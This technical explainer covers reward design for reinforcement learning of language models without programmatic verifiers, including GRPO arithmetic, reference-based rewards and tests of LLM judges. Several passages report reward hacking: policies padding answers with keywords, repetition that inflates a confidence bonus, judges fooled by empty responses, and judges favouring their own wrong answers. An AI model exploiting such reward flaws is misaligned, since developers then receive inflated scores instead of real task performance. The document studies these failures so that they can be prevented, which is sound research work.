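# Designing rewards for reinforcement learning when code cannot check the answer

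## How a reward trains a language model, and what is missing without a checker

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a scoring rule assigns it a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers apply it to large language models late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and usually after it has imitated some example answers. Nobody has to write ideal responses at this stage, but something has to score every response the model produces. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a run of 10,400 updates on 512 responses each, or about 5.3 million responses in total.

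A short script can score the final answer to a mathematics problem by comparing it with a stored one, or score a program by running it against tests. No such script exists for a diagnosis, a legal analysis or an essay, so developers usually have a second language model score the response. The problems this causes depend on how training uses the scores to change the model.

### From a group of responses to an update

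Researchers call the language model being trained the "policy". A widely used procedure for training it is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and still used for the specialist models behind *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

A step of GRPO starts with a prompt. The policy answers it several times, with some randomness in the choice of each word, so the answers differ. Together they form the rollout group. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, Guo and colleagues groups of 16. Each response gets a reward r, and the procedure then asks how that reward compares with the others in the group:

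A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

A is the response's advantage. The training code raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it in responses with a negative one. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change. A cap keeps any one update small. At the common setting of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.012 before the cap takes effect. This calculation comes from *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University.

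In standard GRPO, all the tokens of a response share one advantage, so an update makes the whole response more or less likely and can't single out the sentence where a diagnosis went wrong. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that this can still improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning ends in a right answer with probability α, and flawed reasoning with a lower probability β. In a large group, responses with sound reasoning then have a positive advantage on average, and those with flawed reasoning a negative one. The gap between the two averages is (α − β) divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, even though the reward depends only on final answers. The argument depends on the check being accurate. If a judge passes confident but flawed responses about as often as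 sound ones, the gap shrinks to about zero.

### Six responses to one question

Most rewards have a format part, which checks that the response has the required structure, and a correctness part, which scores the answer itself. Developers then add terms for other qualities they want. Guo and colleagues describe two models. The reward for the first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, gave equal weight to accuracy and format, and the format part required the model to put its reasoning between a pair of tags. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for the later R1 the team added a term for the share of words in the target language. This made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance. *DAPO* adds a length penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows to −1 at 20,480. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, gives a weight of 0.5 to a judge's score against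 a list of criteria, 0.2 each to format and citation quality, and 0.1 to use of the search tool.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Six responses, A to F, answer one clinical question. A judge, meaning a language model that scores responses and so supplies the correctness reward, grades each from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or more counts as a pass. E and F break the required format. The reward is 1 for a response that both keeps the format and passes, and 0 for any other. (The format gate and the cut at 4 are both choices, and other rewards treat the same six responses quite differently.)

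| Response | Format | Judge's grade | Grade passes? | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | kept | 5 | yes | 1 | +1.41 |
| B | kept | 4 | yes | 1 | +1.41 |
| C | kept | 2 | no | 0 | −0.71 |
| D | kept | 1 | no | 0 | −0.71 |
| E | broken | 5 | yes | 0 | −0.71 |
| F | broken | 2 | no | 0 | −0.71 |

The mean reward is 2/6, or 0.333. The standard deviation is 0.471, in the form that Wen and colleagues write out, which divides by the number of responses. So A and B get (1 − 0.333) / 0.471 = +1.41, and the other four get (0 − 0.333) / 0.471 = −0.71. (Dividing by one fewer, the other common definition of a standard deviation, would give +1.29 and −0.65.)

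E has the best grade available and D has the worst, but both get the same push downward. A and B get the same push upward despite their different grades. The update cannot reflect these differences because the reward had already lost them before the advantage was calculated.

### Only differences within a group matter

Adding the same amount to all six rewards does not change the advantages. If every response earned an extra 0.5 for polite wording, the mean would also rise by 0.5, so each advantage would stay the same. A term that every response already satisfies therefore has no effect on the advantages, however large its weight in the formula. Multiplying all the rewards by ten also leaves the advantages unchanged, because the standard deviation grows tenfold too.

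Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. Suppose five responses score 0.80 and the sixth scores 0.81. The sixth gets an advantage of +2.24, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. If the 0.01 difference is only noise in the judge's scoring, the policy trains on that noise as strongly as it would on a real difference of a full point.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. According to the report, dividing biases training toward questions that are very easy or very hard for the policy, because rewards on those questions barely vary and the small standard deviation inflates their advantages. In a group of 16 with one correct answer, that answer gets +3.87 with the division and +0.94 without it. If eight are correct, each gets +1.00 with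 the division and +0.50 without it. In the six-response example, dropping the division gives A and B +0.67 and the rest −0.33.

When all the rewards in a group are equal, each one equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no reward signal to the update. This happens often with a pass/fail reward. If each response passes independently with probability p, a group of G responses is all-pass or all-fail with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a group of six, that is 3% when p is 0.5 and 53% when p is 0.1. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) also derives an upper bound on the size of the update that shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. So the questions the policy almost never gets right, where it has the most to learn, are among those that most often contribute no reward signal.

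The waste can be large. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports a mathematics run that discarded 60.7% of its groups because the answers were all correct or all wrong. *DAPO* discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full. This step raised its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50, the largest gain among the five changes it added in sequence to plain GRPO, though the order may matter. *Olmo 3* filters and refills in a similar way. Both methods still use computation to generate the responses they discard. Mahrooghi and colleagues tried to avoid this by training a small second model to predict, from the question alone, how much the rewards would vary, and using its predictions to choose questions. Across five policies on a large mathematics dataset, this method reached plain GRPO's final accuracy in 28% to 64% fewer updates.

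A reward with more levels also produces fewer ties. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a small model to rewrite search queries, scoring its rewrites in groups of eight. Scores differed within only 6.5% of groups under a hit-or-miss reward, but within about 44% under a finer reward that combined retrieval quality with a judge's marks on four criteria.

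In the control condition, a fine-grained reward built only from retrieval measures left variation in 41.4% of groups, nearly as many, but the trained rewriter did no better than leaving the user's question unchanged. The answer appeared in the top three results 71.94% of the time with the rewriter and 71.91% without it. Adding the judge's criteria to the reward raised the rewriter's figure to 74%. Variation therefore makes an update possible, but the update may not improve the model. The experiment used public questions with known answers, so it is weaker evidence about fields where no reference answer is available.

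### How PPO differs

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO simplifies, uses a learned estimate instead of the group average. It trains a second network, the value model, to predict from a partial response how much reward is still to come. The advantage then depends on how far the outcome differs from that prediction. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) attributes the whole difference between the methods to how they calculate the advantage. *Learning Without Critics* (2025) points out that a value model can assign credit to different points within a response, which a group average can't do. PPO can also learn when every response in a group gets the same reward. If six responses all earn a reward of 1 and the value model predicted 0.4, the policy can still learn from the difference. However, PPO requires a second model about as large as the policy, and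 the value model's predictions are hard to get right because the reward usually arrives only at the end and a long chain of reasoning may reverse its earlier steps. When Guo and colleagues compared the two methods on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse at a common default setting and came close to GRPO after careful tuning. They favor GRPO mostly because it uses fewer resources and is more convenient.

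### Verifier and judge

None of these formulas depends on where the reward came from. The result of a unit test and a rating from a language model enter the calculation as the same kind of number.

A programmatic verifier is code that decides whether an answer is right. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses such code for five of the six domains in its training set of 92,000 problems. For most of the five, the code extracts the final answer from a marked place, normalizes it and compares it with the stored answer. For programming, it runs the response and requires every test to pass. Such code takes little compute and normally gives the same verdict on the same answer, but it still makes mistakes. The *DAPO* team rewrote mathematics problems so that the answers became whole numbers, because software that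 parses formulas can misread them. Code also can't check every kind of answer reliably. Guo and colleagues left mathematical proofs out of their training data because correctness was too hard to determine.

The sixth domain was science, where answers are often open-ended. Cheng and colleagues used a small language model to decide whether a response implied the reference answer, the one they had accepted as correct. They considered both this verifier and the data noisier than in other domains, so they filtered more strictly. After all the filtering, 3,600 of the 232,000 science questions remained.

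Other developers let a judge give more than a yes or no. *Olmo 3* uses code to check mathematics, programming and verifiable instructions. For general chat, it has a language model score each response from 0 to 1, sometimes with a reference answer and sometimes without one. In 2025, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had found them open to reward hacking (raising the reward without doing the task better). They added preference-based rewards for general prompts only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps. By *DeepSeek-V4*, the company was using a judge guided by rubrics (lists of criteria) for every task that was hard to verify. The policy itself acts as the judge and is trained to judge alongside learning to answer.

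Without a checker, the correctness reward is an estimate, and an error in one response's reward also changes the advantages of the others in its group. Suppose the judge gives response C a 4, a false pass. Three of the six responses now have a reward of 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages become +1 and −1. C's advantage rises from −0.71 to +1. A and B, which the judge graded correctly, drop from +1.41 to +1, and the other three drop from −0.71 to −1, so training pushes them down harder.

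The problem is worse when the question is too hard for the policy and all six answers are wrong. A perfect checker would give every answer a reward of zero, so the group would contribute no learning signal. If the judge passes one answer by mistake, that answer gets an advantage of +2.24, the highest that a pass/fail reward can produce among six responses. Filtering out groups with equal rewards doesn't remove this group, because its rewards differ. Even a judge that passes only 5% of wrong answers will, if its errors are independent, produce at least one false pass in about 26% of such groups.

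## Finding something to grade against: reference answers and their substitutes

A diagnosis is easier to judge when the grader can compare it with the accepted one. According to *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025), judging it without that reference is as hard as finding the first mistake in a response. So the first decision in designing a reward is where to get the reference answers. In medicine, exams are an obvious source because they come with answer keys.

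### Turning exam questions into open ones

In *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) collected 192,000 multiple-choice medical exam questions from two public datasets to train HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model. They did not want to train on the questions unchanged, because a model guessing at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, and the reward then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the correct guess.

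The conversion took three steps. The team first dropped very short questions and questions easy enough that three small language models all answered them correctly. Next they dropped questions that ask for the incorrect option or have several correct answers, and had GPT-4o remove any others whose answer might be ambiguous. Finally, GPT-4o rewrote each remaining question without its options and turned the correct option into a reference answer. About 40,000 questions remained, roughly a fifth of the original set.

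One question describes a 51-year-old man with two months of worsening breathlessness and fatigue. His heart rhythm is irregular, the P waves are missing from his ECG, and his left ventricle is enlarged and pumps weakly. It asks for the most likely cause of his heart condition, and the reference answer is "chronic supraventricular tachycardia".

Half of the questions were used for an initial stage of imitation training and the other half for reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o judging each answer against the reference. Reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's average on medical benchmarks from 59.8 to 63.9. Those benchmark questions also have a fixed set of possible answers, so the gain is weak evidence about performance in open clinical work.

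The filters exclude much of that work. A clinician often has to rank several possible diagnoses, choose between treatments with different side effects, or decide whether to order another test. The second step removes such questions because they have more than one defensible answer. An exam question also supplies all the relevant findings, so the reward doesn't cover taking a history or noticing that a result is missing. Nor does it cover explaining the diagnosis to the patient.

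Removing the options can also leave a question with more than one acceptable answer, which the second step was meant to prevent. An irregular rhythm without P waves is the classic sign of atrial fibrillation, which is one kind of supraventricular tachycardia. "Atrial fibrillation" would be a reasonable response, and arguably more precise than the reference answer, but it shares no words with it.

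### How few answers a rule can match

Su and colleagues measured how often a simple rule could do the comparison. They used two collections of Chinese exam material, one with 773,000 school mathematics problems and the other with 638,000 college-level questions from at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law and economics. A rule can reliably check an answer that consists of a single term, but only 60.3% of the mathematics problems and 45.4% of the college-level questions had such an answer.

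The mathematics figure is more surprising, since mathematics is supposed to be the easy case. Popular benchmarks make it look easier than it is. Reference answers average 1 word in GSM8K and 1.3 words in MATH, two standard sets of mathematics problems. In the school problems, they averaged between 34 and 54 words, depending on the level, because many included explanations or answered several sub-questions.

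Su and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a rule that passes any response containing the reference answer. With 20,000 training questions, the model got 26.2% of the multi-subject test right. With 100,000 it got 16.9%. A small judge that compared each response with the reference took the same model from 30.8% to 35.0% over the same range. The rule does reward a response that lists several candidate answers, which may be part of the reason for the fall. (A larger judge, from which the small one had learned, also graded the test, so the comparison probably favors the judge somewhat.)

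### Counting shared words

A rule can be made less strict by giving partial credit for shared words. The simplest version is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both together:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard reward needs only a reference answer and takes almost no compute, but it works badly on short answers. In the heart patient example, "atrial fibrillation" scores 0 against "chronic supraventricular tachycardia", while "ventricular tachycardia", a different and more dangerous condition, scores 1/4. Extra words also lower the score, so a correct diagnosis scores lower in a full sentence than on its own. In Su and colleagues' experiments with the training method RLOO, a close relative of GRPO, the model trained with a Jaccard reward scored 44.6% on mathematics and 16.6% on the multi-subject test, barely above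 its 43.4% and 15.0% before training. With the containment rule, it reached 58.5% and 26.3%.

BLEU, a measure from machine translation, also takes word order into account. Let p₁ be the share of the response's words that also occur in the reference, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on up to four. With equal weights,

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the response is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the response. A response half as long as the reference keeps 37% of its score. BLEU is useless for one-phrase answers, since a three-word diagnosis contains no four-word sequence.

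BLEU does much better on long answers than its reputation suggests. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) took 889 prompts for which users had chosen between two chatbot responses, and checked how often BLEU scored the chosen response higher. With five reference texts written by language models, it did so 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences). Always picking the longer response matched the users' choice 65.1% of the time. Agreement depended heavily on the quality of the reference. It was over 72% with a single text from a strong model but 60.9% with one from a very small model, which is worse than picking by length. Agreement also fell when the reference was much longer or shorter than the responses, and it was poor on mathematics, where equivalent expressions can look quite different.

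Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO, training on 5,000 mostly writing-related prompts. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on four instruction-following benchmarks from 34.3 to 44.6. Training with the reward model instead raised it to 45.9, and training the model simply to imitate the references raised it to 40.0.

A later comparison, *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found that BLEU did worse than imitation on a model of the same size, averaging 31.6 against 36.3 on a different set of benchmarks. Jiang, Wang and colleagues drew their training prompts at random, whereas Chang and colleagues had picked those on which the model's BLEU was lowest to begin with. However the prompts are chosen, BLEU depends on having a good reference text of about the right length. Overlap rewards are still used. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026)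 trains on poetry and meeting summaries with a weighted sum of two of them, 0.6 for shared words and 0.4 for the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

### The policy's own probability of the reference

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so we can compute the probability it assigns to a text it did not write. Several methods use this to score reasoning, because good reasoning should make the right answer more likely. The policy reasons about the question and answers it as usual. The training code then replaces the policy's answer with the reference answer and computes how probable the reference answer is after that reasoning. This requires no judge, and the calculation takes a single pass through the model.

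VeriFree, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, uses the probability of the whole reference, the product of its token probabilities:

R = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If only one wording counts as correct, VeriFree's reward equals an exact-match reward on average. Suppose that after some piece of reasoning, the policy would give the reference answer 70% of the time. Exact match gives a reward of 1 or 0 depending on which answer is sampled, which averages 0.7. VeriFree gives 0.7 every time, removing the randomness that comes from sampling the answer.

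Zhou and colleagues trained on 61,000 questions from many fields, keeping only those with reference answers of fewer than seven tokens. VeriFree raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across 14 subject areas, from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% when a small trained judge supplied the reward. But on the test's health questions, VeriFree trailed the judge at all three model sizes, by 0.6 to 3.6 points. The difference is small, but it is in the direction one would expect if medical answers have more synonyms than most. The exact string "chronic supraventricular tachycardia" may be quite improbable after reasoning that leads firmly to "atrial fibrillation".

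The limit of seven tokens matters because the reward is a product of token probabilities, which shrinks quickly as the reference gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a six-token reference gets a reward of 0.26 and a 100-token reference gets about 0.0000000002. When training only subtracts the group mean from such small rewards, as VeriFree does, the advantages are also close to zero.

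Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, replaced the product with an average:

r = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

They give the example of a three-token reference with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. If the first rises to 0.05, the product grows fivefold, while the average moves only from 0.54 to 0.55. Averaging therefore stabilizes the reward when one token has an unlikely synonym. In their experiments, replacing the average with the product lowered the score on TheoremQA, a test of applying scientific theorems, from 55.4 to 33.5.

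RLPR also computes a baseline r′, the same average computed without any reasoning, and uses r − r′ as the reward, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. All responses to a prompt share the same r′, so subtracting it does not change a group-based advantage unless the result is clipped. The clipping gives zero reward to every response whose reasoning made the reference less likely. Removing this step lowered the TheoremQA score by 2.7 points.

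A 7-billion-parameter model trained with RLPR averaged 53.6 across seven benchmarks, compared with 52.0 for a published model trained with a judge and 49.4 for VeriFree. Yu and colleagues also had people mark responses to 50 general questions and 50 mathematics questions. On the general questions, the average probability separated right from wrong responses better than a rule or a trained judge did, even when it came from a model with only half a billion parameters.

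All these results concern short answers. For long ones, a third option is the logarithm of the product, which is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities:

R = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

In the 100-token example this gives −22.3, which can still differ usefully between responses. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses it for short answers too, because a pass/fail verdict provides so few distinct rewards. NOVER, one of the methods reviewed in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), avoids the problem of scale by ranking the responses in a group according to how well their reasoning predicts the reference. But ranking gives a trivial difference between two responses as much weight as a large one.

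Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared these rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. On mathematical proofs, the models learned nothing from the product. The log-probability did improve their predictions of the reference proofs, but only to the level of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the references. It also shortened one model's reasoning from 474 tokens to 9, and the average probability had the same effect. With almost no reasoning left, the method was in effect supervised fine-tuning that used more compute.

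This is partly because shorter reasoning already correlated with a higher probability of the reference answer before training, so the reward favored brevity from the start. Penalizing short reasoning kept it long but made the results worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a related reward eventually overtook imitation on long answers, after about ten times as much training. For long answers, they measured how well the model predicted the reference text and did not grade the proofs it wrote.

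### Crediting other wordings: conditional expectation reward

The probability rewards score the reasoning and ignore the answer that the policy actually gave. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, score the answer, again without a judge. Their reward is high if the reasoning that tends to produce the policy's answer also tends to produce the reference. For an answer a, a reference a* and the pieces of reasoning s₁ to s_M sampled for the same question,

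R(a) = Σ P(a | sⱼ) × P(a* | sⱼ) / Σ P(a | sⱼ)

This is an average of the reference's probability over the group, in which each piece of reasoning counts in proportion to how likely it makes the answer a. Here are some invented numbers for the heart patient:

| Reasoning | Reference ("chronic supraventricular tachycardia") | "Atrial fibrillation" | "Pulmonary embolism" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s₁ | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
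| s₂ | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| s₃ | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Reward | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.07 |

"Atrial fibrillation" earns the same reward as the reference wording, although a rule-based check would have marked it wrong. Xiao and colleagues' training data contains a similar example. When asked whether quantum physics is deterministic, the policy gave 16 answers in 10 different wordings, and all of them earned a positive reward against the reference "No".

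The same mechanism is also a weakness, because the formula uses only probabilities and ignores meaning. If the policy habitually confuses two conditions, the same reasoning leads to either name, and the wrong one receives a reward of 0.53, just as the synonym did. In a similar case, a counting problem whose answer was 14, the reward was 0.752 for 14, 0.313 for 13 and almost nothing for 94. Xiao and colleagues count such partial credit as an advantage, but for a drug dose it could be a serious fault. The reward also fails when the question is far beyond the policy's ability, because every probability in the reference column is then close to zero, and so is every reward.

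The conditional expectation reward needs a question, a reference answer and a group of rollouts, and it suits answers of up to about a sentence. After training with it on 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 48.7 on six benchmarks, compared with 47.7 with a trained judge and 46.5 with exact match. VeriFree scored lowest, at 44.9, even though in theory it optimizes the same objective as exact match. Xiao and colleagues selected questions by subject and level rather than by answer length, which may have put VeriFree at a disadvantage. With 16 pieces of reasoning per question, training with the conditional expectation reward took 67 hours, ten more than with the judge. With four, it took 56 hours and the model still scored 48.0.

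### Reward chains for long answers

For an answer of several paragraphs, Jiang and colleagues break the reference into pieces that code can check. A language model first lists the key points that a good response must cover. For each point it then picks out keywords from the reference, about 15% of the text in all. During training, the code finds these keywords in the response and compares their order with the order in the reference:

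content reward = average over key points of [length of the longest common subsequence / length of the longer keyword list]

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of keywords that appears in both texts in the same order, possibly with others in between. Suppose the keywords for one point are "blood culture", "antibiotics" and "fluids". A response that mentions all three but swaps the first two scores 2/3. A response that repeats the full list four times scores 3/12, because its list contains twelve keywords. A second component is a set of short programs, also written by the language model, that check style, such as length and headings. The final reward is the average of the two components.

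Dividing by the length of the longer list was essential. When the researchers rewarded only the share of keywords present, the policy learned to write very long answers to include as many keywords as possible, and the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 17.8 on five benchmarks instead of 31.1. In the same setting, training with the reward model gave an average of 28.8, with RLPR 27.5 and with BLEU 23.8. Imitation reached 26.7 with the same 10,000 examples and 30.5 with 100,000. RLPR's small lead over imitation with the same examples fits what Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw on long answers.

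Preparing the data cost $21 in language model fees, and the checks added less than 1% to training time. The method needs a good reference for every prompt, and three references worked slightly better than one. It does not check whether an answer is true. For example, "start antibiotics before the blood culture" and "never start antibiotics before the blood culture" contain the same keywords in the same order. The benchmarks covered general instructions and not medicine or law, where a word like "never" can reverse the advice.

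### Choosing by the kind of answer

If the answer is short and has essentially one wording, such as a number, exact match is hard to improve on. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' larger runs on the MATH problems, one model scored 55.9% with exact match and between 56.1% and 57.4% with the four probability-based rewards. A diagnosis is also short and may well be unique, but it goes by several names, so a judge with the reference answer is the better choice, as it was for HuatuoGPT-o1. The conditional expectation reward is a reasonable substitute if no capable judge is available or running one costs too much, provided that near misses are harmless.

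For a long answer with a reference text, the baseline is supervised fine-tuning on that text, and probability rewards have mostly failed to beat it by much. A reward chain has beaten it by a larger margin using few resources. Where a single false statement matters more than coverage, a human or model judge has to read the response, usually with a rubric.

The hardest case is having no reference at all. One substitute is the policy's confidence in its own response. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested a version of this by adding a bonus for responses to which the original model assigned high probability, given only if they passed a programmatic check. The average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became highly repetitive, since repetition is easy to predict, and the quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Another approach takes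 the most common answer in the rollout group as the reference. This works only when answers are short enough that identical ones can be counted, and it rewards the policy for any mistake that most of its responses share.

Creating a reference is usually better. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that a text from a stronger model is good enough for general writing. In a specialist field, an error in that text becomes part of the definition of a correct answer, so an expert should check it before training starts. For tasks where no single text could serve as the reference, the remaining option is to list what a good response must contain and have a judge apply the list.

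## Testing the judge before training on it

A judge with a good reference answer can still reject a correct response that uses a synonym or accept one that is close but wrong, and once training starts nobody reads its verdicts one by one. Developers therefore need to measure its errors before training, on responses whose quality they know.

### The procedure

Most of the test responses should come from the policy, since those are what the judge will grade in training. If the policy rarely makes an important mistake, such as confusing two similar conditions, an expert can write some responses that contain it. Experts then grade all the responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge grades the same responses with the prompt and settings it will have in training, and the developers calculate two error rates. The false-pass rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts,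 and the false-fail rate is the share of right answers that it rejects.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o, the judge for HuatuoGPT-o1, on 200 cases they had marked by hand. It was 96.5% accurate on answers from the first stage, which produced the examples for imitation training, and 94.5% accurate on answers from reinforcement learning. A rule that searched each response for the reference answer was only 70.5% and 74.5% accurate. An 8-billion-parameter judge the team trained on 20,000 scored answers was more than 90% accurate.

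These overall accuracies mix the two kinds of error. If half of the answers were right, a judge could be 94.5% accurate while accepting 11% of wrong answers and rejecting no right ones, which would reward wrong diagnoses. A judge that rejected 11% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones would have the same accuracy, but it would only withhold some rewards from right diagnoses.

Some judges err mostly by accepting wrong answers, while others err mostly by rejecting right ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards and concludes that language-model judges usually lean toward accepting. One judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM, in a different test, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The wrong answers in the AceMath-7B-RM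 test were artificial corruptions, which may be easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes.

The test also has to be large enough. With 200 cases, an observed error rate of 5.5% is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 10%. Only the wrong answers in the test help estimate the false-pass rate. A judge that accepts none of 50 wrong answers could still have a false-pass rate as high as 6%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 wrong answers with no false passes.

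If the judge gives graded scores, developers should also check that it ranks better answers to the same question higher. Scoring every response one point too high does no harm unless it lifts answers that should fail above a pass threshold. But if the judge gives a 4 to both a good answer and a mediocre one, the reward doesn't distinguish them, even if 4 is a defensible grade for each.

The last step is to repeat the test on responses from the partly trained policy, whose mistakes may be harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite tests by Zhou, Xu and colleagues in which a judge working without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers and 17% of a strong model's. The tests compared different models rather than stages of one training run, so the size of the effect in training is uncertain. The result is still a good reason not to rely on a single test at the start.

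### Agreement between judges

Expert grading is expensive, and developers often compare the judge with a second language model instead. Su and colleagues compared their larger judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with GPT-4o. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was above 0.86 on the school mathematics problems and above 0.88 on the college-level questions. If both judges pass 30% of responses, they would agree on 58% by chance, and a kappa of 0.88 means they agree on about 95%. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts from the Qwen model made little difference, so Su and colleagues used a single verdict from then on.

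High agreement means that the two models would hand out similar rewards, but the rewards could still be wrong. If both models believe that ventricular tachycardia is a kind of supraventricular tachycardia, they will agree on a false pass. Language models learn from much the same text, and they do share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that all nine judges on a panel were wrong about 5.1% of the items, or 51 items in total. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. A standard formula converts the average correlation ρ between the errors of k judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

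effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Nine judges with Kohli's correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The ten open-weight judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to 3.51, and choosing judges from different model families or with different prompt styles did not remove the shared errors. Adding models to a panel is therefore a poor substitute for expert grades.

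A judge's agreement with a model sometimes matches its agreement with people. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small judge that reached a kappa of 0.91 with GPT-4o and 0.90 with human markers, who graded 500 responses to reasoning questions. But they also found that some judges, including both models in Su and colleagues' comparison, pass responses with no content, a fault that a test on ordinary answers would miss.

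Shared errors are a particular problem when one model both writes and judges the answers. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge answers to questions about medical images without a reference answer. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. To separate bias toward a model's own answers from general leniency, the researchers gave each model wrong answers from all six and hid who had written them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the model had written it. At those odds, a judge that accepts half of other models' errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

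A model may miss its own errors when judging even if it doesn't recognize its own style. When the models answered the questions again without seeing the earlier wrong answer, they repeated it or gave a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. A model that misreads a scan while answering will probably misread it while judging too.

A reference answer should reduce this bias, because the judge can compare two answers without solving the problem. In the first stage of HuatuoGPT-o1's training, GPT-4o both wrote the answers and judged them against a reference, and its judgments were still 96.5% accurate. The bias is more concerning when a policy judges its own responses without a reference, even if it has a rubric. Developers can test for the bias by comparing how often the judge passes wrong answers from the policy with how often it passes wrong answers from another model.

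### What random errors do to the reward

Measured error rates are useful because they predict part of the effect on training. The simplest case is a judge whose errors are random. Every wrong answer passes with probability a and every right answer fails with probability b, whatever else the answer contains. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so

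expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × c

If a judge accepts wrong answers at rate a and rejects right answers at rate b, right answers earn more on average than wrong ones as long as a + b is below 1. When a + b equals 1, the verdicts carry no information, as with a judge that tosses a coin. Above 1, training favors wrong answers. The expected reward is a plus the true reward multiplied by (1 − a − b), and subtracting the group mean removes the constant a.

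With a false-pass rate of 5% and a false-fail rate of 10%, the factor is 0.85, which looks harmless. The mix of passes depends heavily on how hard the questions are, though. These are the expected results for 2,000 answers:

| | 30% of answers right | 5% of answers right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers that pass | 540 | 90 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 70 | 95 |
| Share of passes that are wrong | 11% | 51% |
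| Judge's overall accuracy | 93.5% | 94.8% |

On the harder questions, more than half of the answers the judge rewards are wrong. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than on the easier questions, because most answers to the harder questions are wrong and the judge is good at rejecting wrong answers. The judge's accuracy on one set of questions is therefore a poor guide to what the policy will learn from another.

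Judge errors narrow the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers, and dividing by the standard deviation makes this loss larger on hard questions. In a large group, the gap shrinks to 85% of its error-free size when 30% of the answers are right, but to 64% when only 5% are. Even then, a right answer is 18 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. A particular wrong answer passes only occasionally, and its advantage is still negative when averaged over many updates.

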